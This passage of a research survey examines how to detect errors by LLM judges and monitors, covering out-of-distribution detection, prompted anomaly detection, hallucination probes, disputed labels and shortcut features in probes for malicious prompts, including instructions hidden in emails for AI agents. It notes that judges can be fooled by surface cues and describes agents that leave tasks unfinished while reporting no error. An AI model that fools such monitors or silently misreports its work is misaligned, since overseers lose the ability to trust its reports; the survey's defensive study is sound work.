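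The results of the translation experiment imply that a detector could recognize unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be poor at detecting errors. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 72.3% of the English pairs and in 64.4% of the pairs with both parts translated. In an equal mix of these pairs, a detector that flagged every translated pair and no English pairs would have an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar inputs. It would flag 56% of the wrong verdicts but also 47% of the right ones, so its AUROC for errors would be only about 0.55.

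Mildly unfamiliar inputs may be the most troublesome. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. After a few changes, the reward model was overconfident because its accuracy had fallen faster than its confidence. After many changes, its confidence had fallen too, and its calibration was excellent. The energy score detected lightly altered summaries less easily than heavily altered ones, so it was least useful when the model was most overconfident.

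Distance can still limit how wrong a reward might be, under strong assumptions. Suppose the true reward is a linear function of the reward model's features, the features average zero over the reference set, and the fitted weights are close to the true ones. These are the assumptions that Miao and colleagues use to justify their penalty. They imply that

$$\left| r_{\text{true}}(x) - r_{\text{fitted}}(x) \right| \le C \cdot D(x),$$

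where the constant $C$ depends on how accurately the data determine the weights. Subtracting a multiple of the distance then amounts to using the lowest reward consistent with the data. A large $D(x)$ makes a large error possible, but the fitted reward may still be exactly right. The bound also fails if the true reward depends on something the features leave out, in which case a reward model can be badly wrong about a familiar answer.

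## What happens when an LLM itself is the anomaly detector?

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a model's activations are from a reference set. An LLM can instead look for anomalies by reading the data. A user describes normal items in a prompt, adds a new item and asks whether it fits. This requires no training data, and it works with closed models because it doesn't need access to activations.

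*Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) sorts methods by whether the LLM detects anomalies itself or generates material that helps another detector. Later work also uses LLMs to choose a detection algorithm or to write the code that runs it.

### Detecting anomalies from a prompt

*AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested direct detection on five collections of news articles, film reviews and text messages. Each collection has several categories, and one served as the anomaly. The prompt listed the normal categories, and the LLM returned an anomaly score and an explanation for each text. A second version of the prompt also named the anomalous category.

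The table compares GPT-4o's AUROC with that of the best of 18 conventional detectors, which learned from normal texts.

| Dataset | Best conventional detector | GPT-4o, normal categories only | GPT-4o, anomaly also named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| BBC News | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| IMDB Reviews | 0.737 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| N24 News | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.990 |
| SMS Spam | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.986 |

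Yang, Nian and colleagues conclude that LLMs surpass trained detectors, but GPT-4o beats the best trained detector on all five datasets only when the prompt names the anomaly, which turns the task into ordinary classification. When the prompt gives only the normal categories, GPT-4o trails on three datasets, and its average of 0.877 is about the same as the best detectors' 0.881. This comparison favors the trained detectors in one respect, because nobody could know in advance which of the 18 would do best on each dataset. On SMS Spam, the second-best reached only 0.786. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.747 when given only the normal categories.

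A category name gives an LLM little information about what normal texts look like, whereas the conventional detectors had seen examples. Each LLM therefore wrote descriptions of the categories, which were added to the prompt. When the prompt named only the normal categories, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.879 on N24 News and from 0.794 to 0.837 on SMS Spam. When the prompt already named the anomaly, they changed GPT-4o's results by less than 0.02 and lowered Llama's AUROC on N24 News from 0.878 to 0.790.

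### Generating examples for another detector

An LLM can also write extra training texts when normal examples are scarce. GPT-4o produced groups of three keywords, from general to specific, and then wrote one text for each group, which made the texts less repetitive. Adding these texts improved some conventional detectors and worsened others, including DeepSVDD, which draws a sphere around the normal data. Yang, Nian and colleagues suggest that the varied synthetic texts enlarge the sphere, which would let more anomalies fall inside it.

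*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an LLM to supply examples of the unfamiliar data. It studies graphs whose nodes contain text, such as research papers linked by citations. A classifier learns a few topics from labelled papers, and the task is to detect papers on any other topic.

In their first method, GPT-4o-mini reads 200 random unlabelled papers along with the list of known topics, and answers "none" when no topic fits. The papers it labels "none" form a set $V_O$ of presumed unfamiliar examples. The classifier then trains on the labelled papers $V_I$ with an added penalty on the out-of-distribution score $s(v)$:

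$$\frac{1}{|V_I|}\sum_{v \in V_I}\max(0,\, s(v)-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \frac{1}{|V_O|}\sum_{v \in V_O}\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-s(v))^2.$$

The penalty pushes scores for known topics below $m_{\text{in}}$ and scores for the presumed unfamiliar papers above $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{out}}$ is 2, for example, an unfamiliar paper with a score of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the second sum, and one with a score of 3 adds nothing.

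GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled only 72–84% of nodes in test sets where half the nodes were unfamiliar. Training on such labels still raised the AUROC on Pubmed, a set of papers about diabetes, from 0.663 for the best method without unfamiliar examples to 0.899. The gain on the other three datasets was 0.01 to 0.04. Xu, Yao and colleagues suggest that noisy labels help because the papers the LLM mislabels tend to lie near the boundary between known and unfamiliar topics.

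In the second method, GPT-4o-mini writes new papers on unfamiliar topics. The method raised the AUROC on Pubmed to 0.791, but it requires the names of those topics, much like the easier version of the *AD-LLM* test. Neither method trains on real unfamiliar nodes, but the researchers chose settings and decided when to stop training with a validation set in which half the nodes were unfamiliar. Their description of both methods as using no real unfamiliar nodes is therefore true only of the training data.

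*Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the mislabelled normal nodes as a weakness. Its method first groups similar nodes, then uses the LLM's answers only where several nodes in a group point to the same unfamiliar topic. At a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar nodes, its false alarm rate was at least 5% lower than that of earlier LLM-based methods. *GLIP-OOD* (2025) needs no labelled nodes. An LLM invents names for possible unfamiliar classes, and a pretrained graph model compares each node with the known and invented names.

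### Choosing a detector and writing the code

Yang, Nian and colleagues also asked four reasoning models to choose a detector for each dataset. The prompt described the data and included abstracts of papers on the candidate detectors. In most cases, the chosen detectors did better than the average candidate.

This success does not require much analysis of the data. OpenAI's o1-preview chose LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings, the best conventional detector on three of the five datasets, in 13 of 25 queries. It also chose this detector in three of five queries that contained no information about the data or the candidates. A fixed preference for LUNAR could therefore explain much of the model's success. The models' explanations were also generic, with phrases such as "effective for high-dimensional data".

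*AD-AGENT* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. A user types a request such as "Run VAE on cardio.mat", where VAE is a detection algorithm. One GPT-4o agent interprets the request, and others select a software library and algorithm, look up the documentation and write a script. A reviewing agent runs the script on small synthetic data and sends back any errors to be fixed. Two optional agents evaluate the detector and tune its settings.

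The scripts ran without errors in 100% of cases for tables, 91.1% for graphs and 90.0% for time series, and each cost about 1.5 cents or less. These rates do not measure whether the scripts detect anomalies. On the cardio dataset, the DevNet algorithm had an AUROC of 0.03 both before and after tuning, so it almost always ranked anomalies as more normal than normal items.

The appendix's prompt for table data also appears to contain a mistake, because it tells the LLM to fill the test variables from the training file. If the system uses the prompt as printed, its scripts report performance on the training data, and a test run that only checks for errors would not reveal this.

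*Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) describes several related systems for industrial data. In one of them, Argos, an LLM writes rules for detecting anomalies in time series. People can inspect these rules before relying on them, which is harder to do with a score that an LLM gives directly.

### Newer models and too many flags

Tests from 2026 show that prompted LLMs still have difficulty when the definition of an anomaly is specialised. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 runs of AI agents that use software tools. It defines an anomaly as a fault in how the agent worked, such as ignoring an error or changing a file before working out what the user meant, even if the agent completed its task.

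In a test on 2,646 runs, 14.8% were labelled anomalous, but GPT-5.4 flagged 41.6%. It caught 81% of the labelled anomalies, and only 29% of its flags were correct. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled runs, caught the same share while flagging 18.2% of runs, and 66% of its flags were correct.

These labels came from another LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They matched human labels on 93.3% of a sample of 300 runs, but labeling every run normal would have matched 91.7%. The fine-tuned model also learned from DeepSeek's labels, so some of its advantage may come from imitating how DeepSeek labels anomalies.

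Adding a guide to the types of anomaly raised GPT-5.4's F1 score on the human-labelled sample from 0.286 to 0.557. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of flags that are correct. Two other recent models, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K3, also improved. The sample contains only 25 anomalies, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that many of the errors came from missing information about what the annotators counted as an anomaly.

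Results in other areas are similar. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared methods on four sets of computer logs. Fine-tuned transformers were the most accurate, and prompted LLMs were most useful where no labels existed. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested models on seven kinds of text anomaly, and no model was best at all seven.

### A judge without the evidence

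An LLM can also flag nearly everything because the text does not show which cases are anomalous. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but reports no error. The agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded and 596 failed.

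Mistral-Small-24B read the full transcript of each run and scored how likely it was to have failed, from 0 to 100. It gave 640 runs a score of 100 and the other 20 a score of 0. It therefore flagged 97% of the runs, including all 64 successes, and the 20 runs it did not flag had all failed. Of its flags, 90% were correct, which is no better than flagging runs at random, since 90% of all the runs had failed.

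The AUROC follows directly from these counts. No failed run scored higher than a successful one, and 576 of the 596 failed runs tied with every success. Since a tie counts as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{576}{596} \approx 0.483,$$

slightly worse than guessing.

Naagarajan and Streif explain that success depends on the final state of the customer database, which the transcript does not show. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. To check whether the scoring format was the problem, they also asked the judge a yes-or-no question and used the probability of its answer as the score. This produced 642 distinct scores across the runs, but the AUROC was 0.433, so a finer scale did not help.

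The missing database state explains why the judge could not be sure, but it does not fully explain why the judge did no better than chance. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.716, so the transcripts contained some statistical evidence of failure. The result comes from one judge and one prompt. Naagarajan and Streif cite a related study by Advani (2026), in which five judges with five prompting strategies never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. They note that a judge with the task specification and access to the database would face a different problem.

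Their own detector reads the activations of the agent, a Llama model. For each step $t$, it takes the activation $h_t$ just before the agent acts and compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of activations from successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\|\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The largest $z_t$ becomes the score for the run. This reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the same runs. On a separate set of failures in which no tool had returned an error, it reached only 0.624.

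When failures are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the score ranks runs usefully. In another test, Naagarajan and Streif combined the activation score with tool errors and a measure of how unusual the text was. They calculate that, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and only 6% if one in 100 did.

### Checking the flags

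An LLM that labels items as normal or anomalous is a judge, so its flags can be wrong by any standard that applies to other verdicts. GPT-5.4's excess flags disagree with human labels, and Mistral's flags contradict a database state that can be checked. Surface cues could be a particular problem in spam or fraud detection, because the writers want to avoid being flagged. A spammer could, for example, add a note that the message has been carefully checked, similar to one of the cues that Xu and colleagues tested on judges.

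None of these studies checked whether an LLM's flags were correct by reading that LLM's activations. Naagarajan and Streif read the activations of the agent under observation, not the judge's. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) detects anomalies in time series directly from language models' internal features, with randomised models as a control, so it has no written flags to check.

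The *AD-LLM* datasets already have labels, so one could fit a probe to distinguish the correct and incorrect flags of an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B. This would be harder for the Mistral judge because it flagged almost every run. The probe would have to separate the 64 successes from 576 failures, which is nearly the whole task the judge failed at.

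## How does catching a judge's errors differ from catching hallucinations or unfamiliar inputs?

Detecting a judge's errors means finding wrong verdicts, whereas hallucination detection looks for unsupported content in a text and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike the reference data. Researchers use probes and distances on activations for all three. Suppose a model summarises an article and invents a figure. The summary contains a hallucination whatever the judge decides, but the judge is wrong only if it approves the summary. If the article is in a language missing from the reference data, an OOD detector may flag it even when the verdict is right.

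| | Judge failure | Hallucination | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Usually another model's answer | Usually its own answer | Any input |
| Positive case | A verdict that is wrong by a stated standard | A false or unsupported statement | An input unlike the reference set |
| Source of labels | Human preferences or scores, checkable answers, altered copies of an answer | Reference answers or source documents | None for training; the dataset an input came from, for testing |
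| Reference set | None for a probe; unaltered answers when measuring a cue's effect | None for a probe | Normal examples that someone chooses |
| Refitting | For each judge | For each model whose activations the detector uses | For each model, and whenever the definition of normal changes |

### Reading text that another model wrote

The model that wrote an answer may have information that no reader has, such as whether it recalled a fact or guessed. To measure how much this matters, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes on their activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on that model's own.

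One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model will succeed also predict another's success. In tests limited to questions that exactly one of two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A judge's activations may therefore lack some information about what the writer remembered, but the loss seems small.

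*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes the hallucination detector closest to judging. A model called the observer processes retrieved passages, a question and another model's finished response in one forward pass, without generating any text. The detector averages the observer's activations over the response's tokens at a middle layer, rescales each coordinate and reduces the result to 512 components. It then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the response contains something the passages don't support.

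The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported passages, and tested it on 2,700 others. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. Without the reduction to 512 components, the probe fit its training data almost perfectly but reached only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. A stronger penalty on large weights worked as well as the reduction.

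Rathmayr and colleagues also used each observer as an LLM judge, asking it directly whether any part of the response was unsupported. The probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. But the probe had learned from thousands of labels, while the judges had one untuned prompt, which evidently did not suit the model that scored below chance.

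A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations. Its larger version reached an AUROC of 0.864, 0.030 below the best probe. Most of the probe's advantage over the verdict could therefore come from training on labels rather than from access to activations. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so they make different mistakes.

One probe worked on responses from all six models in the benchmark. The table gives its results with the largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B.

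| Model that wrote the response | Responses with hallucinations | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| All six together | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The six separate figures average 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all responses together. In the combined test, the probe also raises its score by ranking responses from error-prone models above those from GPT-4, which requires no information about the particular response.

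All six models had also supplied training data, so the researchers refitted the probe leaving out one model at a time. On average, the AUROC hardly changed, even when the test used passages and questions absent from training. They estimate that leaving a model out lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probe transfers between the models that wrote the text, though all six date from 2023.

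The probe transferred unevenly to another benchmark, HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. It also depends on its observer, much as a judge-failure detector depends on its judge. Loading the observer at a different numerical precision lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) had already tested probes on models that had not written the text, though Rathmayr and colleagues knew of no earlier work that did. It trained detectors for five models, each on that model's own outputs, and then applied them to the other models' outputs. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own outputs. Detectors on larger models did better, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to check a larger one's claims.

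A smaller model's activations can still help locate hallucinations in a larger model's text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tested how well classifiers could find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. With the best classifier design for each model, activations from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 located these tokens in Mistral 7B's text slightly better than Mistral's own activations did. The test contained only 57 such tokens, and simpler classifiers worked better with Mistral's activations, so the result shows at most that the two models' activations are comparably useful.

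### Labels that people disagree about

If a detector can work from a model's activations as it reads, then deciding which verdicts are errors is a bigger obstacle to catching a judge's errors than the fact that judges read other models' text. A source document can often show whether a claim is supported, but there is no comparable reference for deciding which of two sound answers is better.

On MT-Bench, according to Mukherjee and Sitaram, two people agree on 64.6% of comparisons. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$, the same for every pair. Then

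$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.646,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.77$. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would still disagree with any one annotator on 23% of pairs. If that annotator supplied the labels, those verdicts would count as failures, and no detector could predict them from the judge's activations, because they depend on who did the labelling.

By the same arithmetic, a probe could match the MT-Bench labels on 75.6% of pairs, more often than people match each other, without judging better than people do. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore treat human agreement as an estimate of label noise rather than an upper limit on accuracy.

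Comparisons between judges and people can mislead for a similar reason. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that judges often appear to match or surpass people when researchers compare them with a label pooled from several raters. When the human baseline matched the judges' baseline, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

In a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' scores on one criterion had an average correlation of 0.418 with those of individual human raters, but 0.519 with the mean of three raters, which is less noisy. The raters' correlation with each other was 0.474. The judges would therefore have appeared to do better than people if they had been compared with the mean while each person was compared with other individuals.

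When human labels are scarce, agreement among several judges is an appealing substitute. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it with five large models on 1,182 items in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each item. The table gives correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
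| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Their agreement with each other alone would make them seem as reliable as a human panel. The gap was smaller for task quality, which measures whether an answer meets checkable requirements, but task quality was the only checkable criterion in this comparison. Human agreement on hallucinations was also low, so those labels can be contested too.

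A simple model shows why adding judges may not help. Let judge $j$ give the score

$$s_j = q + b + e_j,$$

where $q$ is the quality people see, $b$ a bias that all the judges share and $e_j$ the judge's own error. Averaging many judges makes the $e_j$ cancel but leaves $b$ untouched.

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for such a limit by treating each rater's scores as a vector. After subtracting the means, the angle $\theta$ between two vectors satisfies $\cos\theta = |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. They compared the judges and one human rater with the mean of the other two raters. On task quality, the average of two judges was at 55.5°, closer than the human rater's 56.4°. On linguistic acceptability, the angle fell from 75.4° for one judge to 67.6° for the average of all five. They extrapolate that the average of an unlimited number of similar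 judges would reach 66.5°, compared with 64.4° for the human rater. For hallucinations, the extrapolated limit was 64.6°, slightly larger than the human rater's 63.8°.

A detector that gets its labels from a panel of judges would tend to flag verdicts that differ from the panel's shared view, and would treat errors common to the whole panel as correct verdicts.

### Labels from altered answers

A score can also be wrong without involving a false statement. If a judge takes one point off every essay, it still ranks them perfectly, but with a pass mark of 6 it fails every essay that deserves exactly a 6. Whether that matters depends on how someone uses the scores. In the experiment with Indian languages, judges and people agreed best on task quality, but the judges' scores for it had only 69% of the spread of the human scores.

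An experimenter can measure some shifts in a judge's score without knowing the right score. Xu and colleagues did this by comparing each answer's score with those of altered copies. They used seven unfavourable versions of each of 4,500 answers, which gave 31,500 labels for a judge. Each label records whether the score fell by at least a point. Such a drop is harder to predict than the presence of a cue.

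These labels cover only one kind of failure, and they depend on the experimenter being right that the alteration is irrelevant to the criterion being scored. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that formatting should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source but may properly affect one for professionalism. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage.

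Their system, SANE, uses an AI agent to read a judge's instructions and work out which changes should raise, lower or preserve its score. In one test of a toxicity judge, the agent took a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a belittling remark without any swear words. The toxicity score should then satisfy

$$s_{\text{altered}} \ge s_{\text{original}} - \varepsilon,$$

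where $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation. Across five criteria, SANE produced 108 kinds of alteration that suited the judge's task, compared with seven from a fixed library. Its faithfulness tests ranked 11 judges much as a human-labelled benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the library's tests.

Ludwick and Hsiao test judges using only the scores the judges give, but the same comparisons could supply labels for a probe. Language models also check whether each alteration is valid, so a mistake they share could end up in the labels.

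Hallucination detectors can also use altered text, but the result means something different. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes MetaQA, which rewrites a model's answer in several ways and has a model verify each version. In one example, repeated samples gave the same wrong answer, so a method based on agreement between samples gave that answer a hallucination score of only 0.1. MetaQA gave it 1.0 because none of the rewritten versions passed verification.

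An inconsistency is only evidence that a claim is false, so confirming a hallucination still requires the facts or the source. Under the surface-cue standard, however, an unjustified change in a judge's score is itself the error.

### Unfamiliar inputs and habitual errors

An OOD detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be poor at finding errors, as the experiment with translated summaries showed. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this argument about image classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right,

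$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. An error detector should flag everything outside this set, whereas an OOD detector flags everything outside the familiar data.

In an invented example, a judge marks answers to "Why is summer warmer than winter?" as correct or incorrect. The correct explanation is the tilt of the Earth's axis, but a common wrong answer is that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The reference set consists of English answers, many of them brief. The judge tends to mark brief answers as incorrect. The table shows what an ideal detector of each kind would flag.

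| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An English answer blames distance from the Sun, and the judge marks it incorrect. Only the hallucination detector flags it. | A brief English answer says "the Earth's tilt", and the judge marks it incorrect. Only the judge-failure detector flags it. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A Welsh answer explains the tilt, and the judge marks it correct. Only the OOD detector flags it. | A Welsh answer blames distance from the Sun, and the judge marks it correct. All three detectors flag it. |

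The OOD detector misses the brief English answer because its reference set contains many answers like it. Suppose the set contains 1,000 answers, 300 of them brief, and the judge wrongly rejects 150 of the brief ones. A detector that flags the 50 most unusual answers can catch at most a third of these errors. If brief answers are as typical as the rest, it will catch only 7 or 8. Collecting more reference answers of the same kind would not help, because the distance does not depend on whether the judge's verdict was right.

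Some biases may be strongest on familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher ratings to responses with lower perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to the judge. A detector of unusual text would tend not to flag these responses.

However, predictability does not explain all of a judge's preference for its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity. It measured self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark.

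Distance from a reference set helped Xu and colleagues study surface cues, but only because they built the set from answers without those cues. In deployment, a reference set drawn from past traffic would contain whatever cues are common there, so the judge's usual response to them would look normal.

Distance from the reference features may not reliably measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a familiar input can lie far from those features and that a model can be uncertain about ordinary data. It found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes evaluating classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, since a deployed system receives both. For a judge, such a test would need all four cells of the table, including enough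 wrong verdicts on ordinary answers to show whether a detector can find them.

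## Do these detectors find failure itself, or clues that happened to accompany it?

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled as failures from the rest. If most failures in its training data come from one benchmark, or involve long answers, it can score well by detecting the benchmark or the length. A test set from the same sources contains the same clue, so a good score on that set does not show that the probe has learned anything about failure.

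### A detector that only recognises the benchmark

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts wrong on a hard benchmark and 20 of 100 wrong on an easy one. A detector can only tell which benchmark a verdict came from. It gives every verdict on the hard benchmark a suspicion score of 0.8 and every verdict on the easy one a score of 0.2.

Within either benchmark all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the benchmarks gives 100 wrong verdicts and 100 right ones, which make 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of these pairs, the wrong verdict comes from the hard benchmark and the right one from the easy benchmark, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs it is the other way round, and the detector ranks them incorrectly. The other 3,200 pairs tie. The pooled result is therefore

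$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6400 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3200}{10000} = 0.80.$$

The detector is also perfectly calibrated, because its scores match the error rates of 80% and 20%. Someone with time to recheck only half of the verdicts would benefit from using it to choose which ones. But it can't identify the 20 correct verdicts on the hard benchmark, and it wouldn't help on a third benchmark.

### A hallucination detector and the format of the prompt

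Something similar happened with RAGTruth, the benchmark of responses based on supplied text. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and writing text from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, then one of the leading detectors on this benchmark. ReDeEP combines two measurements: how strongly certain attention heads draw on the supplied text, and how much the layers thought to hold the model's stored knowledge change its prediction.

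The researchers compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, 82% of the data-to-text responses and about 34% of the others contained hallucinations. The rule catches 54% of the responses with hallucinations and flags 12% of those without, which gives it an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.732 for ReDeEP.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth perform on SQuAD, a separate set of questions about passages.

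| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All three tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it data-to-text?" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Probe on SAE features | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 | 0.485 |

For every detector except the probe on SAE features, the pooled figure is well above the figure for any single task. The task is easy to recognise from the activations because the data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format. A linear probe on the last layer identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

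Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation explains most of ReDeEP's performance, so some of it may still reflect a real signal. ReDeEP's score of 0.395 on data-to-text comes from a test with only 27 sound responses, and it reached 0.668 on the same task with the larger Llama 2 13B. The linear probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. Sparse autoencoder features helped slightly on questions but hurt on the other two tasks.

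The near-chance results on SQuAD are harder to interpret. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56, but they reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on their own task, so they transferred poorly partly because they were weak to begin with. The probe that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on about 15,000 RAGTruth responses did transfer to question answering in HaluEval. However, its AUROC of 0.894 on RAGTruth pools the three tasks, so differences between tasks may have raised it.

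A different clue affected SAPLMA, the early classifier of true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Dubanowska and colleagues, found that negating the test sentences reduced its accuracy to chance.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Ordinary cross-validation does not catch this problem. It splits the data into, say, five parts at random, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears on both sides. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes an entire dataset instead. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the result for dataset $i$ is

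$$\text{LODO}_i = M\bigl(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\bigr),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a detector trained on all the other datasets and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied both methods to linear probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Under cross-validation, the AUROC was above 0.99 for all four language models. Leaving whole datasets out of training lowered it by 0.080 to 0.165. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, it fell to 0.829.

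Many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A classifier using SAE features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But leaving a dataset out of training can also lower accuracy when the dataset contains both kinds of prompt. Accuracy on jayavibhav, which is half malicious and half harmless, fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe was trained without examples from it. On safeguard, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

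Like any pooled result, the AUROC of 0.912 can still be inflated by differences in style between sources. Eleven of the 17 datasets in this test (after Fomin merged two similar ones) have only one class, so they have no AUROC of their own, and the pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another. It also mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes, which could lower the result if those scores aren't on the same scale.

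Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Let $w_j$ be the weight of SAE feature $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after retraining without dataset $i$. The retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full detector, 1.8 without one dataset and 0.2 without another, its retention is 0.1, so nearly all of its influence depends on the second dataset. If features with retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts, they make up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

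Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that best identify the dataset, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing those directions made the results worse, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so one can't remove the dataset information without also losing some information about attacks.

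A detector that loses eight points can still be useful. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, the probe on Llama caught 68% of the hidden instructions in datasets it was not trained on. The best practical prompt that asked Llama to judge the same inputs caught 46%.

### Changing one feature at a time

Testing on a held-out dataset can show that a detector relies on features specific to its training data, but not which features. Changing one surface feature and nothing else can help identify them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with models fine-tuned to reject malicious instructions. These defences are not probes, but they learn from the same kind of labels.

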